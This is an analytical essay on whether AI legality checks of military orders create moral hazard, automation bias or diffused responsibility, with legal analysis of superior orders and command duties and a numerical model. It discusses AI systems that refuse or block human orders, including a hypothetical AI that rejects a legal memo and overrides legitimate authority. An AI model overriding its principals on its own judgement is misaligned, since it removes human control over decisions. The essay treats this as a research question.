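# Moral hazard when commanders rely on AI to flag unlawful orders

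## What a legality check is and how relying on it could go wrong

A legality check is an AI function that compares a military order or planned action with legal rules and reports possible breaches. Today, a commander who doubts an order can rely on training or ask a legal adviser, the military lawyer who advises on operations. Software could also warn the commander at the moment of decision, even when no lawyer is available. The worry is moral hazard, an economists' term for taking less care or more risk because one expects someone or something else to prevent the harm or bear the consequences. Officers might stop thinking about the law because software seems to have checked it for them, and when the software misses a breach, the blame might fall on its designers or on nobody.

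### The GenAI.mil case

A rough version of the idea was accidentally tested in public in December 2025. On 9 December the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to commercial chatbots. The War Department (2025) announced that Google's Gemini for Government would come first and that civilians, contractors and military personnel could all use it. Almost immediately, an anonymous Reddit user who apparently had access posted a screenshot of a conversation with the new chatbot.

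In *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*, Wilkins quoted an exchange in which a user posed as a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a boat he suspected of carrying drugs. Two survivors were clinging to the wreckage, and the commander ordered another missile to kill them. The user asked whether any of this violated Defense Department policy. The AI replied that several of the actions would violate both that policy and the laws of armed conflict, and that killing the survivors was "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

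The evidence that this exchange took place is thin, though stronger than a single screenshot. Wilkins concedes that a random Reddit post would mean little by itself, and relies on the news outlet Straight Arrow News, whose military source had access to the chatbot and described getting a similar answer. According to The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth’s Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes*, that source pointed Straight Arrow's reporters to the Reddit thread, so the two witnesses may not be fully independent. Neither account names the user or describes a commander acting on the answer.

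The hypothetical was closely based on a real event. On 2 September 2025 US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean and then struck it again, killing two survivors. The New Republic attributes the second strike to an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But Anderson and Orpett (2025), in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*, recount closed hearings in Congress at which Admiral Frank Bradley reportedly said that he gave the order himself, about 41 minutes after the first strike, and that Hegseth had never told him to kill everyone. Bradley's reasons were that part of the boat was afloat and seemed to hold cocaine, and that the survivors might have drifted to safety and gone back to trafficking.

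The Reddit prompt mentioned none of those reasons. Anderson and Orpett think they are weak, since the survivors apparently had no means of calling for help and almost any shipwrecked fighter might in theory be rescued and return to the fight. A fuller prompt probably should have produced the same answer. Still, the omission matters because any legality check can assess only the description of events that someone gives it.

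The question was also about as easy as any in the law of war. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* points out that the Pentagon's own Law of War Manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. A chatbot that answers this question correctly could do much worse on a doubtful airstrike in a crowded town. The article also argues that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict) did not apply to the strike, because the United States was not in an armed conflict with the traffickers. On that view, the order was unlawful under human rights law and the ordinary law of murder. If so, the chatbot reached the right result partly through the wrong body of law, which would be awkward for an officer who had to defend an objection to a superior.

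Press coverage and more strikes followed. By early December 2025 the campaign had reached 22 strikes and at least 87 deaths. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) put the toll the following September at 223 people in at least 68 strikes. By then Ben Saul, a United Nations expert, had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders under international law, while the administration maintained that they were lawful. It would be odd to blame the chatbot for any of this, because nobody had connected its answer to the chain of command and nobody had a duty to read it.

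GenAI.mil grew quickly, reaching 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the addition of models from two more companies. Personnel interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) mentioned help with writing orders as one early use. An officer can therefore draft an order and ask about its legality in the same window, whether or not anyone designed the system for that.

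### What a purpose-built check would do

Unlike the system in the Reddit episode, a purpose-built check would examine orders routinely, without waiting for a curious user. A flag is its warning that an order may be unlawful, and a clearance is its statement that it found no legal problem. Silence can also work as a clearance. If the system examines every order but displays something only when it detects a problem, officers will soon read an empty screen as approval, regardless of the instructions in the user manual.

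The check can take three forms, which differ in how much stands between the officer and the action:

- A *warning* appears on the screen, and the officer can carry on without responding.
- A *required acknowledgement* holds the process until the officer confirms having read the flag, perhaps with a written reason for going ahead.
- A *block* stops the order from moving through the system until a human with the right authority lifts it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a design for armed robots that suppresses unlawful fire, is an early relative.

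A human decision to go ahead despite a flag or a block is an override.

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, similarly sort military AI into tools, coaches and enforcers. They distinguish coaches from enforcers by whether the human can disregard the machine, which they treat as a matter of degree. In their intermediate example, a drone warns soldiers that they are attacking civilians. If the soldiers can ignore the warning, they keep nearly all their freedom. If the drone also records that they ignored it and reports them to headquarters, they keep less, although nothing physically stops them. By that standard, a check's label matters less than the difficulty and consequences of overriding it. A required acknowledgement with a permanent log, for example, may constrain an officer more than a block that a friendly colleague can lift in five seconds.

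One objection applies mainly to blocks. Holland Michel argues in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that a person is not obeying the law just because a machine stops them from breaking it. Compliance depends on a link between a person's intention and a rule. A machine's refusal breaks that link, so the result is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing". This is a conceptual argument about autonomous weapons, with no data on how officers behave. It is strongest against a block that nobody can lift. If a human can lift the block, someone still has to decide whether to follow the law, though it may no longer be the officer who gave the order.

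For all three forms, someone must also decide whose reading of the law the check applies. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a general who orders an AI-run army corps to secure the US Capitol and supports the order with a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI concludes that the memo is unsound. If it defers, it may assist a coup, but if it refuses, it puts its legal judgement above that of the legitimate authority. The boat strikes raise a milder version of the same problem. Anderson and Orpett mention that the government justifies the campaign with a classified opinion from the same office. A check bound by that opinion would presumably clear the first missile but might still flag the second, since Anderson and Orpett think killing the survivors was probably unlawful even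 on the government's own theory.

The officer's position matters as much as the form of the check. An officer who checks an order she has *received* must decide whether to obey, question or refuse it. A flag gives her grounds to object, but objecting is risky. Campbell notes that refusing an order the military considers lawful can bring immediate punishment and end a career. An officer who checks an order she is *about to issue* can change it without confronting a superior. But she may well want the operation to go ahead, and she or her staff will usually have written the description that the check examines.

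The same person can receive an order and give one within an hour. According to the first press reports, Bradley received an order from Hegseth to kill everyone aboard and then ordered the second strike himself, though his testimony later contradicted those reports. The Reddit example also mixed the two roles. The user asked as the commander giving the order, and the reply dealt partly with the duty of the subordinate who would receive it.

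### Moral hazard, automation bias and diffusion of responsibility

The term moral hazard comes from insurance, where it became common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Braynen (2013), in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, gives the standard example of a person whose insurer will repay a loss in full and who therefore has little financial reason to be careful, especially if a claim will not raise the premium. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, says the problem arises when people share a risk and their private actions affect how likely the bad outcome is. The two conditions are therefore that someone else bears at least part of the cost and that the person's care is hard to observe. If an insurer could watch every policyholder lock the door each night, it could require this in the contract, and the problem would mostly go away.

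Both conditions can hold for a commander. Suppose an hour of careful review lowers the chance that she lets an unlawful order through by 10 percentage points, and that letting one through would cost her 100 units in punishment and disgrace. The hour is then worth 10 units to her. If she expects to carry only half the blame, because the software's makers will carry the rest, the hour is worth 5. If she also expects the check to catch four in five of the orders she would otherwise have missed, it is worth 1. In symbols, the value of the hour is

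s × (1 − d) × r × L

where L is the full penalty, r is the reduction in risk from an hour's review, s is the share of the penalty she expects to bear, and d is the fraction of her misses she expects the check to catch. If the hour costs her 3 units of time and sleep, she reviews the order when there is no check and skips the review when there is one.

Skipping the review is not always a mistake. If the check catches four in five and she still carries the whole penalty, her hour may do more good elsewhere. But L covers only her penalty, not the harm to the people under the shells, who bear that whatever happens to her. Unlike a careless driver with good insurance, a commander often doesn't share the danger she creates, and legal liability is one of the few things that make her bear some of the consequences. A check that reduces her liability therefore weakens a safeguard that was already limited.

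The observability condition is just as hard to meet. A log can show that an officer clicked "acknowledge" at 02:14, but not whether she thought about the order first. Holmstrom worked out when adding imperfect information about a person's conduct improves a contract that otherwise depends only on the outcome. Roughly, the information must reveal something about the person's effort that the outcome does not. A click does not meet this requirement if careful and careless officers produce it in exactly the same way.

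Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It needs no incentive, so an officer who would bear all the blame can still fall into it because she sincerely trusts the machine. In the formula, her s is 1 and her estimate of d is too high. The bias produces omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which she acts on its wrong advice. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a possible commission error. During the war with Iran, US forces began to act on a false report, produced partly with AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Wartime haste could explain the reaction without any special trust in software, and the task was intelligence analysis, so the episode shows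 at most that a similar error is plausible with a legality check.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less duty to act when others share the decision. It can happen even when they have no false beliefs about the machine and no hope of escaping punishment. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operator, told Campbell that intelligence personnel, strike controllers, commanders and lawyers can all take part in a deliberate strike before anyone fires a weapon, and that any of them can object. But each could also leave the objecting to someone else, and a legality check adds one more apparent participant.

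Suppose Major Ortiz has orders to shell a warehouse. A clinic moved into the building last month, but the legality check uses an old map, so it raises no flag. With no flag to consider, Ortiz approves the fire mission in twenty seconds.

Perhaps Ortiz hurried because everyone in the brigade knows that investigators drop a case once they see a clearance. That is moral hazard, and the remedy is to change her incentives with a rule that a clearance never reduces her liability, backed by reviews that examine her reasoning. Or perhaps she knew that a clearance wouldn't protect her from a court martial, but hurried because the check had been right two hundred times in a row. A harsher penalty would do little to reduce this automation bias, since she doesn't think she is taking a risk. She needs to see the check fail in training, or to write down her own view before its output appears. Or perhaps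 she noticed an ambulance on the drone feed and felt uneasy, but assumed that the legal adviser or the intelligence officer, who were watching the same feed, would speak up. Naming one person who must state aloud that the target is lawful might reduce this diffusion of responsibility, but more training on the software's error rate would not.

Real cases will combine all three, so an army that has diagnosed only one can put all its effort into the wrong remedy.

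### Three fears and the opposing claim

People who distrust legality checks tend to express a general unease about machines and conscience. That unease becomes useful once they turn it into testable claims.

*Officers check less.* Honest officers who have a legality check miss more of the unlawful orders it fails to flag than officers working without one. An exercise could test this claim by inserting fictitious orders of known legal status and counting how many officers in each group notice the unlawful ones. The claim is wrong if officers with the check catch the unflagged orders just as often. Some users may instead reject good advice. DefenseScoop quotes a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force who refused to use GenAI.mil at all until somebody explained what it was for.

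*Blame moves elsewhere.* After a check clears an order, officers may feel less responsible for it, or investigators and courts may hold them less responsible. These effects need separate measurements, since one could occur without the other. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) lists programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders and their superiors as candidates for blame. Some written policies already try to prevent this shift. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), every user must verify the output of GenAI.mil and is accountable for any product derived from it. But people may not feel bound by such a rule or enforce it. About a week after GenAI.mil opened, troops were asking DefenseScoop's reporters who would be to blame if an AI error that nobody caught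 led to a death.

*A clearance is used as cover for an unlawful act.* The fear is that an officer who already means to do something unlawful, or would rather not find out whether it is, obtains a clearance and later produces it as proof of good faith. Signs of this would include records of repeated queries, reworded slightly until the flag disappears, and clearances offered as a defence in investigations. The boat-strike prompt suggests this might take little effort. A user who described the cocaine as the target, and mentioned the survivors only as people who might summon other traffickers, could plausibly have received a more hedged reply.

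Supporters of a legality check claim, however, that a warning can sharpen an officer's judgement and help her to object. At the Peleus trial of 1945, over the killing of shipwrecked sailors, the court's legal adviser remarked that no soldier can carry a library of international law or have immediate access to a professor of it. A legality check would provide something like that access. It might also direct attention to a fact that a tired officer has overlooked. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that when he drafted standing procedures with GenAI.mil, it covered points he had never considered. Supporters hope a legality check would have the same effect, although the corporal was doing paperwork and judging his own results.

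A legality check also gives a subordinate more standing to object. A captain who tells a colonel that an order "feels wrong" has only her own opinion to offer, but if she can point to a flag with the rule displayed beside it, the colonel has to answer it. Probasco and Jang similarly suggest that an AI coach might support the autonomy of troops on the ground rather than undermine it, provided the troops can still ignore it. They say this possibility needs research, and they doubt that coaching alone would stop a massacre.

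The claim can also be tested. If it is right, officers with the check should detect more unlawful orders and object to them more often. If their own judgement has improved, some of the gain should remain after the check is switched off. Even then, the fears could still be justified, because the same officers could catch more of the orders that the check flags and fewer of those that it misses.

Probasco and Jang build their argument on the My Lai massacre of 1968, during which the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed among the American soldiers and challenged Lieutenant William Calley. Calley told him to mind his own business. An AI flag would hardly have swayed Calley any more than Thompson did. If it had made a difference, it would more likely have been to the men receiving his orders.

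## Settle which duties the law leaves with the commander

The rules on unlawful orders were written for people and don't mention software, so an army that introduces a software legality check has to work out how the rules apply when the software flags or clears an order. The answer depends heavily on whether the officer received the order or gave it.

### The defence of superior orders

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime under orders is still guilty unless three things are all true: she was legally obliged to obey, she did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters mostly for war crimes.

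US military law starts from the opposite presumption. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), which makes obedience to orders a defence to any offence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The prosecution must disprove this defence beyond reasonable doubt, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) repeated in the appeal of a soldier who said he had orders to use his military working dog in interrogations.

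In a separate opinion in *United States v. Smith* (2010), Chief Judge Effron pointed out that an accused's belief, even a reasonable one, cannot make an unlawful order lawful. An AI tool's clearance cannot do so either, because at most it changes what the officer believes.

Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as the Orders Project reproduces it, subordinates must refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal. But they need not screen orders for questionable points of legality, and they may presume an order lawful "absent specific knowledge to the contrary". A legality check would do the screening that the manual excuses them from doing. Anyone who disobeys an apparently lawful order risks punishment, and the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in time of war.

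Other countries set different thresholds for refusing an order. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares the doctrine of nine states. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful act as one that shocks the conscience of any reasonable person. German soldiers may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a software project that might have supported the Iraq war. A US lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 and left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. An AI check on orders in a multinational headquarters would therefore need a different setting for each nation's officers.

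### Calley and manifest illegality

Lieutenant William Calley's appeal over the My Lai massacre shows how a court applies the American test. *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross casebook, contains long extracts from the 1973 judgment. A court martial had convicted Calley of murdering 22 villagers, including infants and old men, after his platoon entered the village without meeting hostile fire. Calley testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told the troops to kill every living thing and later ordered him by radio to "waste" the villagers he had detained, but Medina denied it.

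The trial judge himself decided whether such an order would be lawful, and he told the court members that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody was illegal. The members had to decide whether Calley knew this. If they were not sure that he did, they had to ask whether a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it in the circumstances. On that second question, the judge told them, Calley's own view of the order did not matter.

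Calley's lawyers wanted a more lenient test, under which a soldier is guilty only if the order's illegality would be obvious to a person of "the commonest understanding". They argued that under the trial judge's version, slow-witted soldiers could be punished whether they obeyed or disobeyed. Judge Quinn, who wrote the court's opinion, thought the wording made no difference in this case, because even the most ignorant man in the army must be presumed to know that he could not lawfully kill these people. At least one private, James Dursi, had refused to fire when Calley ordered him to.

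Chief Judge Darden dissented in *United States v. Calley*. He worried that the ordinary-person standard let courts punish soldiers for what amounted to simple negligence, after the army had trained them to look to their superiors for direction. He would have required proof that almost everyone in the armed forces would have recognised the illegality at once, and that the accused should have done so given his own age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. He refused to assume that Calley would have lost under that test, because that was for a military jury to decide.

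The majority opinion is most useful for a legality check where it discusses harder cases. Quinn accepted that it is unreasonable to expect a soldier under the stress of combat to make "a refined legal judgment" and then convict him for guessing wrong on a point where there may be considerable disagreement.

A clearance therefore has little legal value for a subordinate. If the order is manifestly unlawful, she is guilty of obeying it whether or not the software cleared it. If its illegality is debatable, she already has a defence, and the clearance only helps to show that she didn't know the order was unlawful. A flag matters more, because she may lose that defence after a flag showing her what is wrong with the order. The check could thus increase subordinates' legal exposure, the opposite of what people worried about moral hazard fear.

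Defence lawyers could still argue that a clearance is one of the circumstances the test takes into account. No court has decided whether a person of ordinary sense, given a clearance by an official system, would have known that the order was unlawful. A clearance could hardly have saved Calley, who could see whom he was shooting. A court martial might be more receptive if the case involved disputed intelligence about a building several miles away.

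### Duties of the officer in command

An officer who gives an unlawful order cannot plead obedience unless a superior ordered her to give it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute makes a person who orders a crime responsible for it. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge, so carelessness is usually not enough. It defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

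It can be enough under Article 28, on command responsibility, which covers crimes that her troops commit because she failed to control them properly. A military commander is liable if three conditions hold:

- She had effective control of the troops.
- She knew that they were committing crimes or about to, or "should have known" in the circumstances.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

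Suppose one of Major Ortiz's captains plans to shell a village in revenge, and the check sends Ortiz a flag that she doesn't read. She could be liable for his crime, although an equally careless order of her own might not make her a war criminal. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, so a defence minister who never opened the same flag would have a stronger case than Ortiz.

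A commander also has duties before any crime occurs. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. They must therefore check the law as well as the facts. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and not attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Grimal and Pollard regard the duty to take precautions as customary law that binds every state.

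"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Grimal and Pollard note that an earlier US formula mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian considerations. In practice, lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available to her at the time. A platoon leader under fire may have time for one look through binoculars, while a headquarters that has watched a building for three days can be expected to know who goes in and out.

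The duty to take precautions can fall on people who never see the target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides AI-assisted targeting into stages. The first is the legal decision about which people or objects count as lawful targets. Staff then choose a method for sorting potential targets and the features to sort by, before anyone classifies a particular person or building. Wolf argues that precautions apply at every stage. On that view, the officers who enter a legal rule into an AI check in March may owe a duty of care to people whom an artillery battery shells in June.

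Wolf's main illustration is a disputed press report about Lavender, an Israeli system that allegedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for signs that they were militants. According to the report, a human operator checked only that the proposed target was male. If the report is accurate, a human approved every target, but almost always without verifying it.

Article 82 of the Protocol, which Yoram Dinstein quotes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021), requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. The ICRC describes this as an obligation of each state under both treaty and customary law, so it falls on Ortiz's government and not on Ortiz. It probably doesn't require a lawyer beside every battery commander.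 The drafters in 1977 plainly had people in mind, and a government that replaced its lawyers with a software legality check would have a weak claim to have met the obligation. Giving the check to junior officers who never had a lawyer within reach doesn't raise that problem.

### Can a clearance excuse an officer?

Whether a faulty check excuses the commander depends on what the check got wrong. In Ortiz's warehouse strike, the check's old map did not show the clinic. She made a mistake of fact, because she thought she was shelling a warehouse. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses her only if it negates the mental element of the crime. It probably would here, since she could not intend to attack a clinic she did not know existed.

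US military law is similar but adds a condition for some offences. A reasonable and honest mistake about a material fact is a defence. Oliver, a senior judge on a military appeals court, quoted this rule in the case of a driver who said he did not know his licence had been suspended when he drove onto a Marine base. An honest mistake may be enough if the offence requires something like premeditation or specific intent, but the mistake must also be reasonable if the offence requires only general intent.

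A clearance is decent evidence that a commander was honest, but weaker evidence that her mistake was reasonable. A court would want to know whether Ortiz could see the date on the map and whether anything else on her screen contradicted the clearance. If her own staff had typed "warehouse, no civilians" into the system, the clearance would only have repeated their assumption. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, which is mainly about Australian law, that officers must take reasonable steps to validate what a system tells them before they issue an order. He adds that past reliability doesn't guarantee future performance, which would weaken Ortiz's case if she had relied on two hundred correct results in a row.

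Now suppose the map was current but the check got the law wrong. It correctly identified the clinic but treated it as a lawful target because wounded fighters were receiving care there. That is a mistake of law, since medical facilities do not lose their protection by treating wounded fighters. If Ortiz believed the check, Article 32 would not excuse her unless the mistake negated a mental element of the crime or she qualified for the defence of superior orders. That defence is available only to an officer who received the order, and it fails if the illegality was manifest.

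American courts are similarly strict, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces showed in *U.S. v. Maynulet* (2010). Captain Rogelio Maynulet, who commanded a tank company in Iraq in 2004, shot a badly wounded, unarmed driver after a car chase. He said he did it to put the man out of his misery, and argued that a training slide headed "Humanity – unnecessary suffering" had led him to think this was lawful. The court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the court-martial panel consider a mistake of law. Another slide told soldiers to care for the wounded, and a card in Maynulet's pocket told him not to engage anyone whose wounds had put them out of the fight. He also had time to ask his superiors or medical staff before he fired.

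The opinion mentions a narrow exception for someone who relies on "the decision or pronouncement of an authorized public official or agency", and notes that relying on a lawyer's advice is not a defence in itself. A clearance has some features of each. The army built or bought the system, loaded the rules and told Ortiz to use it, so her lawyer could argue that the government had misled her. But the clearance concerns a particular course of action, as a lawyer's advice does, and no authorised official has decided anything about that strike.

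The comparison with legal advice is probably the better one. A human adviser could have asked Ortiz how old the map was and whether anyone had watched the building that morning, and he could later testify about what she told him. Even his mistaken approval would not excuse her by itself, so it would be strange if software's approval did. Some statutes give special weight to reliance on legal opinions, but only in particular settings.

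The exception for official pronouncements might apply more readily to a rule that the army's senior lawyers had formally approved and published through the check. As of March 2010, the court had never heard a case that relied directly on this exception, and no court has applied it to a legality check. An army can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its regulations that a clearance is not an official legal decision. The Marine Corps already requires users to verify GenAI.mil's output, which makes unquestioning reliance harder to defend. These points do not settle what the designers or the state might owe the victims.

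### What an ignored flag proves

Flags can be wrong, so a flag does not prove that an order was unlawful. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and the check catches 9 of them but also flags 50 lawful ones. Only 9 of its 59 flags, or about 15 per cent, would be correct. A prosecutor with only a flag as evidence would struggle to show that the officer *knew* the order was unlawful.

"Should have known" is easier to establish. A 15 per cent chance of shelling a clinic is enough reason to spend five minutes checking, if five minutes are available. The flag would then matter because of what the officer would have learned by following it up. Ignoring it looks like strong evidence that the officer should have known if a call to the intelligence cell would have revealed the clinic, but much weaker evidence if nobody could have established the truth before the strike.

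The wording of the flag matters too. A red triangle labelled "possible breach" gives an officer almost nothing to act on. If she opened a message saying that the building has housed a clinic since 4 May, with the source attached, she can hardly claim that she thought it was a warehouse, unless she had good reason to distrust the source. If the flag cites a legal rule, she may honestly disagree with its interpretation. Her disagreement would not normally excuse her if she gave the order. If she received the order, the disagreement might help to show that she did not know the order was unlawful, but she would still have to satisfy the ordinary-person test.

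A US officer can also be punished for dereliction of duty without proof of a war crime. The elements of the offence, as reproduced by the Orders Project, include negligent failure to perform a duty that the person knew of or reasonably should have known of. The duty can come from a treaty, regulation, lawful order or standard operating procedure. The maximum confinement for neglect is three months, or 18 months if it results in death or grievous bodily harm. A written procedure that requires officers to resolve every flag before firing would therefore create a duty they could be punished for neglecting, while general guidance to "consider" flags may not.

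No court has decided whether an unread flag is enough to show that a commander should have known. The answer might depend largely on how many other flags she received that day. An officer who received three has little excuse for missing one, but if she received three hundred, whoever set the threshold for flagging may be at fault.

### Must a commander use a check that is available?

Grimal and Pollard think commanders will eventually be obliged to use "embodied AI" in some cases. By this they mean future systems able to refuse an order to use force, and their examples range from a missile to command software. They start from Article 57, which requires a commander to do everything practically possible to verify a target. They argue that if a machine can carry out an additional assessment using live data, she must sometimes use it, and that choosing an alternative that causes more civilian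 harm would breach her duty. They add that a machine able to make such an assessment must also be able to refuse, and that commanders will have to "respect" its refusal.

Their design would check each order in stages, starting with whether it is authentic. The system then checks whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. Finally, it checks the order against other treaties and the army's own rules. If the order fails, the system can respond in three ways. In *passive refusal*, it informs the person who gave the order and lets her give a similar one. In *active refusal*, it rejects the order but allows similar orders, and in *preventative refusal*, it blocks similar orders too. Grimal and Pollard suggest that such a system aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988 might have detected the signal from Iran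 Air Flight 655 and stopped the ship from shooting down the civilian airliner.

The argument for using the machine is fairly strong, and in one respect it is stronger for a legality check than for the weapons they discuss. They accept that a commander need not use a precise munition merely because it would cause less damage, since she may have only a few and need them elsewhere. Software doesn't run out, so an officer with a working check and two minutes to spare can't justify skipping it by saying she was saving it for another attack. She might still be unable to use it because she lacks a connection or the target is about to fire.

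But the argument assumes that the machine improves verification. Grimal and Pollard are writing about future systems so capable that people might regard them as conscious, and they compare the benefits to those of an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet. A legality check that officers trust too much could also make verification worse overall, and Article 57 would hardly require a precaution that increased the risk to civilians. The legal question therefore depends partly on whether a particular check helps, and an army needs evidence about that before requiring commanders to use it.

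The case for requiring commanders to obey the check is weaker than the case for requiring them to use it. Article 57 places its duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. A refusal gives those people a reason to look again, but it doesn't relieve them of the decision. Grimal and Pollard come close to this position themselves when they discuss an order to launch nuclear weapons. They prefer passive refusal, which they describe as a word of caution that assists the commander without overruling her.

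In the same discussion they write that if the machine finds no reason to intercept the order, "the order must be followed". This is a design choice when applied to the machine, but it would be wrong as a rule for the human officer, because an order to kill prisoners remains manifestly unlawful when the software fails to flag it. Elsewhere they doubt that a commander could meet her own duty by deploying a machine capable of taking every feasible precaution. An officer may therefore have to use a good check and still look at the drone feed afterwards.

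### One strike, four outcomes

Suppose a colonel orders Ortiz to shell the warehouse. In the lawful version, the building holds rockets and nobody else is nearby, while in the unlawful version it houses the clinic. Ortiz fires in all four cases in the table.

| Outcome | Ortiz's legal position | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared and lawful | She has committed no war crime, and would not have done so without the clearance either. If she skipped feasible verification, she neglected a duty, although it harmed nobody. | Whether reading a clearance can ever amount to doing "everything feasible". |
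| Flagged but lawful | She has committed no war crime. She should still be able to explain why she overrode the flag. | Whether failing to investigate a flag that turns out to be false is a punishable neglect. |
| Cleared but unlawful | If the map was wrong, she probably lacks the knowledge that a war crime requires, but a visible ambulance could support a charge of neglect. If the check misread the law, she needs the defence of superior orders, which fails if the illegality was manifest. | Whether a clearance from an official system counts as an official pronouncement, and whether it affects what an ordinary person would have known. |
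| Flagged and unlawful | If she read a flag that told her about the clinic, she will find it hard to deny knowledge, and superior orders will probably not protect her. If she never read it, she may be guilty of neglect but not of intentionally attacking a clinic. | How much a flag proves when the check often raises false alarms. |

If the flag is false and Ortiz refuses to fire, she has disobeyed a lawful order. The rules that the Orders Project reproduces require immediate compliance unless the order explicitly or implicitly allows delay, and they do not list a mistaken software warning as a defence. A court martial might well be lenient with her, but no court has decided whether reasonable reliance on a false flag excuses disobedience.

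Her safest response is to pause and ask the colonel. Walker-Munro describes a duty in Australia to seek clarification of ambiguous orders, and a mistaken flag from the AI creates much the same need. An army could protect her by naming the person who must answer her and issuing a standing order that permits a short delay while a flag is unresolved, so that she would be following orders while she waited.

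Suppose instead that the flag is correct and Ortiz follows it up. She calls the intelligence officer, who tells her the clinic moved out last week. She records the answer and fires, but the clinic is still there. She has made a mistake of fact. The log helps show that the mistake was honest, though it would have counted against her if she had ignored the flag. A court would still ask how the intelligence officer knew, and whether the drone overhead could have shown her the patients waiting outside.

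## Estimate whether a check would reduce unlawful acts

An army should require commanders to use a legality check only if fewer unlawful orders would go ahead with it than without it. Arithmetic can show which quantities matter and how bad each would have to get before the check did net harm, but it can't establish whether the check would reduce unlawful orders.

### A simple model

Let h be the share of unlawful orders that officers stop without a check, whether by refusing, withdrawing or correcting them. The share that goes ahead is 1 − h. With a check, it becomes

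k × [(1 − c)(1 − h′) + c(1 − a)]

where:

- c is the share of unlawful orders that the check flags.
- a is the share of those flagged orders that officers then stop.
- h′ is the share of unflagged unlawful orders that officers still stop.
- k is the number of unlawful orders people propose once the check is in place, divided by the number they proposed before.

The term (1 − c)(1 − h′) covers orders that neither the check nor the officers catch. The term c(1 − a) covers orders that the check flags but officers carry out anyway.

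Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful, and officers working alone stop 70 per cent of those. All figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | c | a | h′ | k | Unlawful orders carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check (h = 0.7) | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Good check, officers as alert as before | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Good check, officers stop few unflagged orders | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 |
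| The same, but people propose 50% more unlawful orders | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Weak check, officers stop few unflagged orders | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 9 |

With a good check and alert officers, the number of unlawful orders carried out falls by more than half. If the officers then stop only a fifth of the unflagged orders, the army loses most of that gain but is still better off than before. The check does net harm only if people also propose more unlawful orders. It breaks even when k is 1.25, meaning that people propose 25 unlawful orders instead of 20.

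Inattention alone can't make the good check harmful. If officers stopped none of the unlawful orders it missed, h′ would be 0 and 5.6 unlawful orders would go ahead, still slightly fewer than 6. When k is 1, a check still helps at h′ = 0 only if c × a is greater than h. The good check narrowly meets this condition, at 0.72 against 0.7. The weak one reaches only 0.45, so it helps only while officers keep stopping more than half of the unlawful orders it misses.

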